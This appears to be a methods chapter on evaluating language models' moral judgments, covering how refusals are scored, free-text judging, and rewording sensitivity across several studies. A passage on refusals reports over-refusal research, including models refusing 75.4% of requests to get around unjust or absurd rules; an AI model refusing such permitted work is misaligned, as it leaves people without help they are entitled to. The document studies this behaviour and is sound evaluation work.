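For GPT-4o on the original trolley prompt, 14 answers out of 100 were "yes", 17 were "no" and 69 were neither. The formula becomes 0.14 + 0.69q, and each scoring rule amounts to a choice of q:

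| Rule | Assumed q | GPT-4o, trolley (14 yes, 17 no, 69 neither) | o3-mini, footbridge (2 yes, 12 no, 86 neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop non-answers | The share among clear answers | 45% | 14% |
| Count them as not endorsing | 0 | 14% | 2% |
| Count each as half a "yes" | 0.5 | 48.5% | 45% |
| Fill in the most common clear answer | 0 or 1 | 14% | 2% |
| Worst-case bounds | Anything from 0 to 1 | 14% to 83% | 2% to 88% |

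Dropping non-answers is common. Scherrer and colleagues do it, as do Didenko and colleagues in their main analysis. Resampling until the model commits, as Dickerson and colleagues did, relies on the same assumption, since the extra draws only add answers the model was already giving. Pfeffer and colleagues drop refusals in their graph but keep hedged answers in the total. That method would give GPT-4o 14 out of 79, or 18%. The tables in both trolley studies keep every response in the total, so non-answers count as not endorsing.

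Scherrer and colleagues assign a score of one half only when a model gives no valid answer to a scenario under a particular question template. GPT-4o gave 31 clear answers, so their rule would score it at 45%, not 48.5%. The rule can also produce sudden jumps in the score. In a batch of ten responses, one "yes" and nine refusals score 100%, while ten refusals score 50%, the same as an evenly split model.

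Didenko and colleagues' second analysis fills gaps with the most common answer. Applied to GPT-4o's answers, this rule turns all 69 non-answers into "no", because "no" leads "yes" by 17 to 14, and the share of "yes" becomes 14%. If two of the "no" answers had been "yes", the same rule would have given 85%. The rule is much safer on Didenko's own data, where few answers were missing and repeated answers barely varied.

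Worst-case bounds count every non-answer first as "no" and then as "yes". They need no assumption about q, but the distance between them equals the non-answer rate. Neither Pfeffer and colleagues nor Himmelreich reports them, though they help settle part of the dispute. In the original trolley data, GPT-4o's share of "yes" lies between 41.5% and 69.3%, and o1-mini's is at least 99.2%. The gap between the two models therefore remains however non-answers are scored, and it closed only when the wording was changed.

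The bounds are less helpful for the footbridge dilemma. In Himmelreich's 1,000 answers to the original prompt, o3-mini's share of "yes" could be anywhere from 3.4% to 91.9%, and GPT-4o's from 0.1% to 3.9%. The ranges overlap slightly, so these answers alone can't establish which model has the higher share of answers in favor of pushing.

Sometimes the main conclusion holds however the non-answers are counted. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports one answer from this small 2024 model to each of 31 versions of the trolley problem. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11. The share for intervening is 95% if the non-answers are dropped, 61% if they are kept in the total and 97% if they are all counted as favoring intervention. Intervening wins a majority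 in each case, but how strongly the model favors it remains unclear.

### Telling the model not to refuse

An experimenter can also try to prevent refusals. Scherrer and colleagues found that some commercial models refused to answer a small set of scenarios when asked directly, so they added an instruction that discouraged refusals. The models then answered most scenarios, although several still refused some of the ambiguous ones.

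Instructing the model to choose an option raises the response rate but may also change which action it chooses. Suppose that without the instruction, 40 out of 100 answers favor reporting the safety record, 10 favor speaking to the colleague first and 50 are refusals. Reporting then has 80% of the clear answers. With the instruction, there are no refusals and 60 out of 100 answers favor reporting, so its share falls to 60%.

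One explanation is that the 50 recovered answers split 20 to 30 and none of the others changed. Another is that pressure to commit also changed answers the model would have given anyway. The experimenter can check for this in scenarios the model never refused. Those scenarios have no missing answers to recover, so any change beyond the noise floor must come from the instruction itself.

### Is a refusal a moral response?

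The formula for q treats a refusal as missing data, as if the model had chosen an option but withheld it. This fits the view that refusing is a safety behavior unrelated to the model's judgment of the case. Pfeffer and colleagues take this view of outright refusals, which they think most likely came from restrictions on violent content. But they say a model that hedges may be acknowledging that the question is ethically ambiguous.

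Himmelreich goes further and argues that neither kind of non-answer is evidence of a model's moral stance. He considers the objection that refusing could itself be a moral response, and replies that GPT-4o often went on to discuss the dilemma at length. That reply isn't very convincing, since a person who declines to choose and then explains the difficulty is also responding morally. The rewordings support his claim better. If GPT-4o's refusals reflected a moral objection to giving advice about who should die, it should have refused at least as often when the prompt spelled out the deaths, but it said "yes" every time.

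Some refusals seem to come from misreading the question. In Pfeffer's data, Himmelreich found 28 answers in which o1-mini treated the footbridge dilemma as a real crisis and suggested mental health resources. Counting these as judgments about pushing would be wrong.

Research on requests for help offers some evidence that refusal and moral judgment are separate. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even though they engaged with the reasons against the rule in most cases. Pattison and Manuali conclude that refusal is decoupled from the models' ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. But a model could, without contradiction, judge a rule unjust and still think it shouldn't help someone break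 it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that three model families represent refusal and moral judgment separately, but acknowledges that this alone doesn't show that refusals ignore moral content.

There is also evidence that refusals can depend on what is at stake. For each request that conflicted with a professional code, *TenetBench* included a legitimate request based on the same scenario. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 conflicting requests but only 7 of the 279 legitimate ones. A model that reacted only to the topic would have refused far more of the legitimate requests.

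Models also often give moral reasons for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of refusals gave ethical reasons and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. A stated reason may not be what caused the refusal, but a refusal without one provides even less to interpret, so there is less reason to read GPT-4o's refusals as moral responses than those of a model that explains itself.

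*Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) suggests treating the pattern of refusals as a result in its own right. For a scenario test, this would mean publishing the refusals and hedged answers for each scenario next to the choices. How to score them depends on the test's purpose. If the model will advise people, a refusal is part of its behavior and belongs in the total, because the person who asked gets no recommendation. If the test is meant to measure which action the model prefers, counting a refusal as a vote against an action adds a judgment the model never gave.

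The footbridge results show how hard it is to infer that preference from a refusal. When Himmelreich printed "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", o3-mini's refusals fell from 86% to 52%, and "no" answers rose by the same amount. When he described the case in full, the refusals disappeared and "yes" rose from 2% to 71%. The change of order suggests that the refusals stood in for "no", but the fuller description suggests that most of them stood in for "yes".

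## Does a model choose the same action when it answers in its own words?

An experimenter can avoid option lists and yes/no questions by describing the falsified safety record, asking what the model would do, and reading the reply. This removes label pull and answer-word pull, because the model has no letters to pick and no "yes" or "no" to say. The model can also propose an action nobody listed, weigh reasons before choosing, or never choose. But the reply then has to be matched to one of the test's actions. This step is called transcription, and a second language model, the judge, usually does it.

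### Versions of a free-text question

Free-text prompts differ in how much they leave open:

| Prompt after the safety-record story | What the model can do | What can still distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| "You could report it now or speak to the colleague first. What would you do?" | Pick, combine or reject the two actions, or hedge | The order in which the prompt mentions them |
| "What would you do?" | Propose anything, or hedge | The judge's decision about which action a new proposal resembles |
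| Either of these, plus "State the single course of action you would take." | Commit to one plan | Pressure to commit when the model has no preference |

Suppose the model replies to the first prompt, "I'd tell my colleague this morning that I'm reporting it this afternoon." That plan contains both actions, and a judge could reasonably record either. The model might reply to the second prompt that it would take the equipment out of use and find out who signed the record, which matches neither action. Instructing the model to commit reduces hedging but restores much of the forced choice that free text was supposed to remove.

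### The same propositions in two formats

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared multiple-choice and open-ended answers from models released in 2023. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

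When the prompt listed the four answers but didn't tell the models to pick one, the most compliant of ten models gave a usable answer only 76% of the time. Zephyr (a small open model) and three of the four GPT versions never gave one. In a hand-coded sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended answers from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that had complied most with the multiple-choice format. For the open-ended answers, they used ten prompts that asked each model to express its opinion in a blog post, a podcast or a similar setting. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its own words. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition.

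Röttger and colleagues describe the result as a shift toward right-leaning and libertarian answers. Of the economic changes, 67% for GPT-3.5 and 70% for Mistral went from left to right, and 85% and 69% of the social changes went from authoritarian to libertarian. But every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, so the political direction depends on how the propositions are worded. Models move right when they stop agreeing with a left-wing proposition and become more libertarian when they stop agreeing with an authoritarian one. If the multiple-choice format makes models more likely to choose "agree" in general, that could produce the whole pattern without any change in politics.

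An earlier study that Röttger and colleagues review fits this explanation. GPT-3.5 appeared much more centrist when the researchers negated the propositions, as it would if it tended to agree with both a proposition and its negation. A proper test would present each proposition and its negation in both formats.

The formats differed in more than the option list. The multiple-choice prompt required a label and included a warning that the user would lose their job if the model didn't pick one. The open-ended prompt required a longer text and included an instruction to take a clear stance. The reversals could come from any of these differences.

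Free-text answers weren't stable either. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions across the ten open-ended prompts, and Mistral on 10, compared with 23 and 14 across ten multiple-choice prompts. The open-ended prompts produced fewer contradictions even though they changed the whole setting, while the multiple-choice prompts differed only in small details such as "view" instead of "opinion". Röttger and colleagues suspect that part of this reduction reflects a general tendency to disagree in open answers, which leaves fewer opportunities for contradiction.

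More recent models still respond to wording in free text. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious political topics in multiple-choice and free-text formats. Premises that favored one side of an issue moved the models' answers toward that side, and the effect was particularly strong in free text. However, models had to agree or disagree with the premise itself in the multiple-choice version and answer a question that contained it in the free-text version, so the two effects aren't directly comparable.

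### Short choices and long arguments

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked whether a model's short and long answers imply the same values. They used DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma offers two actions, and each action is linked to values drawn from a list of 301. For example, reporting the safety record might express honesty and courage, while speaking to the colleague first might express loyalty.

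For the short answers, each model picked an action. Nair and Wang then estimated how strongly it favored each value with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team video games. The values behind the chosen action count as the winning team, and a value's rating rises if its teams keep winning regardless of which other values are on them.

For the long answers, Nair and Wang had each model write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred. They used GPT-4o to identify the arguments and the values in each. A value that first appeared in the second of ten arguments received a position of 0.2, and they averaged these positions over all replies. They treated a lower average as a sign of a stronger preference.

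One study tested five small open models from 2023 and 2024, both before and after training as assistants. The preferences in short and long answers correlated weakly, and assistant training improved the correlation only modestly. Preferences from replies with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched preferences from replies with five.

The long-form measure records only the order of the arguments, so these results don't show that the models chose different actions. A model could recommend reporting in both formats and still open its long answer with an argument for loyalty. The prompt also requires the model to rank its own values, so part of the gap may resemble the one Mahajan and colleagues found between the values models state in the abstract and the values they act on in dilemmas.

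Measurement noise would weaken the correlation too. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. Two formats that measured identical preferences would correlate at only 0.55 if their reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.6. Nair and Wang repeated the long answers ten times at a temperature of 0.9. One model, OLMo, was inconsistent across these repeats, which they suggest may explain why its short and long answers matched so poorly.

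### Current models and concrete dilemmas

Huang found much closer agreement between formats. The free-text experiment used the same 20 dilemmas as the yes/no tests and 21 of the 23 model configurations, leaving out both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Each prompt contained the story and one of twelve fixed instructions. One instruction begins "You must decide. What would you do?" and then asks for a single course of action, without a yes/no or letter answer. Huang writes in the main text that the models saw the two courses of action, but the instructions don't list them, so the models had to find them in the story.

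Two judges, a Claude Opus model and a GPT model, read all 23,035 replies. Each judge recorded one of the two actions or no clear commitment:

| Outcome | Replies |
|---|---|
| Both judges recorded the same action | 22,471 |
| Both recorded no clear commitment | 111 |
| One recorded an action and the other no clear commitment | 159 |
| The judges recorded opposite actions | 0 |
| The Opus judge refused to classify the reply | 294 |

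The first row gives Huang's headline commitment rate of 97.5%. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the 22,741 replies they both scored. The Opus judge refused to classify 294 replies, all of them about the two veterinary dilemmas, and these make up more than half of the replies not counted as commitments. The GPT judge found a commitment in 291 of the 294, so 97.5% slightly understates how often the models committed.

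But a model that has to decide will usually do so even if it has no preference, so the high rate only weakly supports Huang's argument that the models weren't neutral when they answered "no" to both approving and opposing an action. The rate also doesn't show how often the models would commit if a user simply asked for advice.

Huang then scored each model's stance on each dilemma from its replies, from −1 if every committed reply favored one action to +1 if every one favored the other. Across the 18 main dilemmas, the median correlation between these scores and the model's separate acceptability ratings was 0.87. The lowest was 0.77, for GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, and the highest was 0.94, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. The scores' median correlation with the balanced yes/no answers was also 0.87.

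Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull toward "no". Its free-text stance correlated at 0.84 with its ratings but at only 0.70 with its balanced yes/no answers. The yes/no format seems to have partly obscured preferences that showed up in free text.

A model's chosen action can change between formats even when its stances are highly correlated. Suppose a model's ratings give stances of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 on three dilemmas, while its free text gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The correlation is 1, but the sign flips in the first dilemma, so the free text favors a different action there. Correlation also can't reveal a bias that all the formats share. Huang never changed the story text, so if a model favored whichever action the story mentioned first, its ratings, yes/no answers and free text could all reflect that.

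### Why the two studies can both be right

Huang's result is compatible with Röttger and colleagues' because the two studies made different comparisons. Röttger and colleagues compared open answers with multiple-choice answers that always asked for agreement with the original proposition. Huang compared open answers with ratings and yes/no answers averaged over opposite wordings, which cancels much of the bias from any one form of the question. A single yes/no question would have made Huang's formats look inconsistent too. For example, Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning almost always answered "no" when "yes" was listed first, so those answers were little evidence of which action it favored.

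The models and materials also differed. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are far weaker than the models Huang tested in 2026. A dilemma describes one situation, while a proposition such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" leaves a model to decide what "free" means and which cases to consider. A long essay gives the model more room to settle on a different interpretation.

The instruction to commit to an answer is a less convincing explanation, because both studies included one in their open-ended prompts. The studies also summarized their results differently. Röttger and colleagues counted the propositions on which the majority answer reversed, while the other study reported a correlation of 0.87, which can occur even if answers reverse on several close dilemmas.

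To find out which difference matters most, researchers could give current models both the political propositions and the dilemmas, each in balanced multiple-choice form and in free text, and count how often answers reverse between formats in each set.

### The judge as a source of error

A judge reads its own prompt, which lists the possible classifications in some order and under some labels. It can therefore have the same position and label pulls as the model under test. Huang checked for this by swapping the order, replacing the labels with neutral ones and repeating the identical request:

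| Check | Classifications that changed: Opus judge | Classifications that changed: GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | 2 of 2,269 | 9 of 2,304 |
| Neutral, counterbalanced labels | 2 of 1,130 | 3 of 1,152 |
| Three identical repeats | 5 of 2,273 | 17 of 2,304 |

These changes were all about whether the reply had committed to an action, and none went from one action to the other. They were about as rare when Huang altered the judge's prompt as when the judge ran again with the same prompt.

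Using judges from two companies also guards against a judge consistently misreading its own company's models. The two judges agreed on 98.9% of replies from Anthropic's models, 99.6% from OpenAI's and all of those from Google's. But both judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement alone doesn't establish that they are right.

To check the judges more directly, Huang coded 120 replies without seeing their classifications, deliberately including many difficult ones. Huang's coding matched the Opus judge's on 88% of the replies and the GPT judge's on 78%. In the 174 comparisons where both Huang and a judge found a commitment to an action, they disagreed about which action only once. Huang coded 25 of the replies twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so the Opus judge agreed with Huang about as often as Huang's two readings agreed with each other. One author's judgment is a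 limited standard, though, and other readers might classify some replies differently.

Röttger and colleagues ran a less demanding human check. Two of them coded 200 open answers, and their GPT-4 judge matched the agreed coding for 99% of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's. But 158 of the 200 answers disagreed with the proposition, and only 10 took neither side. The high agreement therefore gives little evidence of how well the judge separates a hedged answer from a weak commitment.

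Where the judge draws the line between committed and uncommitted replies can affect the result much more than occasional misreadings. If 60% of replies favor reporting and the judge mistakes each action for the other 1% of the time, the recorded share is 59.8%. A set of 100 replies might instead include 40 that clearly favor reporting, 30 that clearly favor speaking to the colleague first, and 30 that say, "I'd talk to them and report it if their explanation didn't hold up." A strict judge treats the last group as uncommitted, so 57% of the committed replies favor reporting. A lenient judge counts that group as speaking first, which lowers the share for reporting to 40%.

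In Huang's data, the GPT judge was stricter than the Opus judge. In 146 of their 159 disagreements, the GPT judge found no commitment where the Opus judge did. Nearly half of the disagreements (77) concerned one dilemma about an endowment, so the choice of judge could affect the result for that dilemma even though it hardly affects the overall average.

### Is free text closer to real use?

Röttger and colleagues argue that open-ended tests are more realistic, citing studies of how people use chatbots. Users rarely ask a model to answer on a four-point agreement scale, so there is good reason to doubt that questionnaire answers carry over to ordinary conversations. But open-ended prompts can also be unrealistic, since few people ask a chatbot to write a blog post expressing its own opinion and to take a clear stance.

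Some real questions also list options in a particular order, such as "Should I report this or talk to him first?" When software uses a model to approve or reject a request, a yes/no answer may be closer to real use than an essay. A single free-text question also misses much of what happens in ordinary conversation, where the user may reveal their own view, ask for a draft email instead of a decision, or push back on the first reply.

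Free text is the better test if it more accurately predicts what a model does in use. Researchers could collect conversations, with permission, in which people ask for advice about conflicts at work, and have several readers record which action the model recommended, if any. They could then write balanced multiple-choice questions and free-text questions about the same situations, with and without an instruction to commit to one action, and see which format best predicted the recommendations. In the safety-record scenario, a useful case would be a user who asks only for help writing to the colleague. If the model writes the message without mentioning a report, it has helped the user speak to the colleague first, even if it would choose "Report it now" in the test.

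## Does the choice survive a rewording of the scenario or question?

A change in a model's answer after a rewording reveals an artifact only if the new version means the same as the old one. Three kinds of rewording are worth keeping apart:

| Kind of rewording | Example from the safety-record item | What a changed choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | "A. Report it now." becomes "A) Report it now" | An artifact |
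| Paraphrase | "A colleague has falsified a safety record" becomes "Someone you work with has faked a safety record" | An artifact, if the sentences really mean the same |
| Added or stressed fact | "The record covers the brakes of a school bus" | Possibly good judgment |

People disagree about which rewordings count as paraphrases. One example is changing "Should I report it now?" to "Is it permissible to report it now?", a switch from "should" to "permissible" that Himmelreich also made in the trolley prompts. A researcher studying advice could treat the two questions as paraphrases, because someone who wants advice might ask either. But an action can be permissible without being what you should do. Someone who finds both reporting now and speaking to the colleague first acceptable, but prefers speaking first, answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, and the difference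 isn't an artifact. Saying that you should report but that reporting is impermissible would be much harder to defend.

### Six forms of one question

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues tried to measure a model's choice by posing the same question in several forms. They used three templates, whose wording Shi and Scherrer (2024) give in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*. "A/B" labels the actions with letters, and the model must answer with a letter. "Repeat" has no letters, and the model must copy out one action. In "Compare", the model must answer yes or no to whether it would prefer one action over the other. Each template presents the actions in both orders, which makes six forms.

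These forms change the response format more than the wording. A/B allows label pull, Compare allows answer-word pull, and the order can affect the choice in all three. The measures below can't separate these effects.

The marginal action likelihood is the share for an action averaged over the forms, here with equal weights. Action entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. For an action with share p, it is

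H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 for an even split, about 0.72 for an 80/20 split and 0 when the model always picks the same action. The consistency score measures how far the forms differ from their average. With equal weights, its definition simplifies to

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the average share − average entropy within forms)

Here are three invented models' answers to the safety-record item. The middle model always picks the first-listed action, and the order of the actions doesn't change the other two models' answers.

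| Share for reporting | Marginal likelihood | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within forms | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every form | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% in one order, 0% in the other | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% in A/B and Repeat, 30% in Compare | 70% | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The first two models have the same marginal likelihood and differ only in the last two columns. The third shows how lenient the score can be. Scherrer and colleagues set their consistency threshold at 0.6, so a model that averaged 0.73 would pass even if one template regularly reversed its majority choice.

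Sampling noise, by contrast, lowers the score. Scherrer and colleagues drew ten answers per form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones. With ten answers, a model truly split 50/50 under every form would score about 0.94 on average, because its six sampled shares would differ by chance.

In the clear scenarios, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, most of the 2023 models favored the commonsense action. Among the exceptions, three small OpenAI models were fairly certain within each question form but changed their answers when the template or option order changed. The smallest Google and BigScience models were uncertain under every form. These two groups would have looked alike if judged by marginal likelihood alone.

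Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios. Seven, including GPT-4, had an average marginal entropy of 0.7, roughly an 80/20 split. The models were about as consistent in ambiguous scenarios as in clear ones.

Newer models are more decisive. In late 2025, Sauter and Schirmer (2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*) gave 22 models 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, some slightly edited, in the same six forms. Nineteen of the models leaned in most scenarios toward the action that kept the moral rule, and most models clearly favored one action in each scenario.

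### What a flip rate needs to be compared with

Many studies of rewording report a flip rate, which is hard to interpret without a noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is run twice. For a model that picks reporting 70% of the time, the noise floor is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. With 100 pairs of answers, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about five points, so a flip rate of 45% after a paraphrase is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

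A flip rate can also miss a real effect. If the share for reporting is p under the original wording and q under the paraphrase, then

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With p at 70%, different values of q give these results:

| Share after the paraphrase | Disagreement between wordings | Average disagreement within a wording | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 36% | 33.8% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 42% | 42% | 0% |
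| 62.5% | 45% | 44.4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 58% | 42% | 16% |

In the first row, the paraphrase moves the share by 15 points, yet the flip rate is below the original prompt's 42% noise floor. The model has become more consistent, so fewer pairs disagree. An experimenter therefore has to resample the paraphrase as well as the original and subtract the average of their two noise floors. What remains is exactly the squared change in share:

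flip rate − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

To test a paraphrase on one scenario, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Collect two equal batches of answers to the original wording and one to the paraphrase, mixing the calls together so that an update to the model can't affect only one batch.
2. Compare the change in share between wordings with the change between the two original batches.
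3. Pool the original and paraphrased answers, shuffle them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by as much as the real ones.

If a model picks an option 70% of the time, two batches of 20 answers typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance, and two batches of 100 by about 6. Twenty answers per wording are therefore too few to detect most paraphrase effects.

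Testing many scenarios also shows whether the effect is general. If a paraphrase makes reporting a more common answer in some scenarios and a less common one in others, the squared changes don't cancel out. As in Huang's analysis, the uncertainty estimate should come from resampling scenarios instead of individual answers.

### Rewritten Reddit dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest of these rewording experiments in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from early 2025 on Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in up to 11 ways. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 then assigned fault to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answered that more information was needed. This produced 129,156 judgments at a temperature of 0.4.

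The rewrites fall into three families:

- "Surface" rewrites removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- Point-of-view rewrites retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang.
- Persuasion rewrites added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

A flip means that the model's verdict on the rewrite differed from its most common verdict in three runs of the original. The last column of this table estimates how often that would happen without any rewriting:

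| Model | Surface | Point of view | Persuasion | Published noise floor | Comparable noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 2.8–5.5% |

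Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits flipped verdicts about as often as noise would. But they measure noise as the share of posts on which three runs weren't unanimous, which is higher than the chance that one new answer would differ from the majority of those runs. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time, three runs will include a disagreement 14% of the time, but a new answer will differ from their majority only 6% of the time. For any model that varies between two verdicts, the noise floor that should be compared with the flip rate is between one third and two thirds of the published figure.

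By that standard, the surface edits had a small effect on every model except perhaps DeepSeek V3. Some of those flips may be legitimate, though. One edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where those details could well matter. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and agreed that all kept the core conflict, but one flagged unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

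None of these edits changes only punctuation or separators. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a 2024 paper in which Sclar and colleagues found open models highly sensitive to prompt formatting, but that result predates current models.

### Was it the point of view?

Changing the point of view flipped far more answers than noise could plausibly explain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as evidence that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally informative. However, the answer labels also changed, from ones such as "You're the Asshole" for the original posts to ones such as "At_Fault" for the rewrites. A person can be slightly at fault without being an asshole, so this is another disputed paraphrase, like "should" and "permissible".

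The first-person rewrites suggest that the labels matter. The original posts were already in the first person, so these rewrites mostly removed the forum's slang. For example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" became "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" They still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person versions. Judging the original posts with the new labels would show how much of the effect comes from the labels.

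The persuasion rewrites belong partly to the third kind of rewording, because they can add evidence. For example, the added line "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a reason to blame the narrator more. Other additions contain only the narrator's opinion. In one post, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models blamed nobody. The rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models then blamed him. Across all posts, lines of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points, although they were meant to lower it. A reader might reasonably find such a line defensive, so not all of these flips are clearly artifacts.

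### Where the verdicts flipped

Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with 8.9% flipping. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one flipped much more often. The exact rates are doubtful, because the paper gives both 54.0% and 30.2% for "no one at fault", and its higher category rates can't average to the 12.4% it reports for all rewrites. Models also flipped more on posts where their repeated answers to the original had varied, as the near-tie arithmetic predicts. The abstract and the results section report different correlations, so the strength of that relationship is also unclear.

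About 58% of flips were reversals, meaning that the verdict on whether the narrator was to blame changed. The rest only redistributed blame, for example from the narrator alone to both parties. For GPT-4.1, 28% of flips were reversals, compared with 78% for Qwen2.5. Reporting only flip rates would therefore make these two models look more alike than they are.

### Changing the instructions around an unchanged story

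Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the elicitation protocol, meaning the instructions around the story. Each model judged 100 unmodified posts under the original protocol and three alternatives:

| Change from the original protocol | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Explain first, then give the verdict | 22.8% |
| Put the instructions in the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions | 22.5% |
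| Give only the story and let the model reply freely | 55.0% |

They conclude that protocol matters more than anything else they varied. However, a second model sorted the free replies into the five verdicts, and it matched two human readers only 48% and 56% of the time, while the readers matched each other 68% of the time. Some of the 55% in the free-reply result must therefore come from the sorting. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all.

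The comparison between the other two protocols and the rewrites is also weaker than it looks. The protocol test used 100 posts split equally among four verdicts, while more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed only the other party. The protocol test therefore had a larger share of fragile cases, which would raise its flip rates even if protocol and point of view mattered equally. Moving the instructions to the system prompt also shortened the verdict definitions, so the 22.5% doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

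Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts only slightly more consistent across protocols. On a larger set of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, the model gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols 67.8% of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it.

### Adding a reason to break the rule

Sauter and Schirmer changed the scenarios on purpose. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. They added up to three variations to each of their 302 scenarios:

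- The consequentialist version spells out a benefit of breaking the rule, in this case preventing innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional version describes the hostages' terrified screams.
- The relational version makes the hostages your family.

For each version, they compared the marginal likelihood of the rule-breaking action with its value in the original. Nearly all 22 models shifted toward breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. Consequentialist additions had the largest average effect.

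A model that became more willing to kill the leader after learning about further crimes wouldn't be showing an artifact. The emotional version is a less clear case, because it mostly stresses something a reader could already assume, that the hostages were terrified.

Sampling noise can't explain a shift that goes in the same direction for almost every model. But Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't include morally irrelevant edits as a control. Adding a sentence about the weather to the same scenarios would show how much any extra text moves the choice, and adding an equally long reason to keep the rule would show whether models follow the reason or favor whichever action the text discusses more.

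They checked whether flips came from near-ties by counting, for each model, the scenarios where the rule-breaking action's original share was between 40% and 60%. Models with more of these scenarios generally had higher flip rates. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few such scenarios but still flipped often under the emotional or consequentialist versions, so their flips are better evidence that the added context mattered.

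### The human comparison group

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 unpaid volunteers, 86% of them from European cultural backgrounds, on 20 of the scenarios. Each person saw one version of each scenario and was told to follow their first intuition. People shifted toward breaking the rule by 8 points in the consequentialist versions, 11 in the emotional ones and 12 in the relational ones. The models, by contrast, responded most strongly to consequences. The human intervals overlap heavily, so the order of the three effects in people is uncertain.

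The comparison of individual scenarios is weaker still. Each scenario had four versions, and only about 33 people saw each version, so a scenario's measured shift has a typical error of around 12 points, as large as the biggest average effect. Sauter and Schirmer correlated these shifts with each model's and concluded that models could agree with people on the original scenarios without shifting as people did. That may be true, but with 20 scenarios a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and most of theirs were lower. Measurements this noisy would produce low correlations even if the models did respond like people.

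### Does averaging over wordings find a preference?

As with option orders, an average over wordings describes the model's choices under a randomly chosen wording. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst decides how likely each wording is, and that different weights can lead to different conclusions. The third invented model above chose to report 90% of the time under two templates and 30% of the time under the third, Compare. Weighting the three equally gives 70%, leaving out Compare gives 90%, and using only Compare gives 30%, which reverses the majority choice.

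Compare two sets of results from four paraphrases:

| Shares for reporting | Average | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 64%, 68%, 72%, 76% | 70% | A moderate preference that survives rewording |
| 100%, 95%, 80%, 5% | 70% | Strong choices that depend on the wording |

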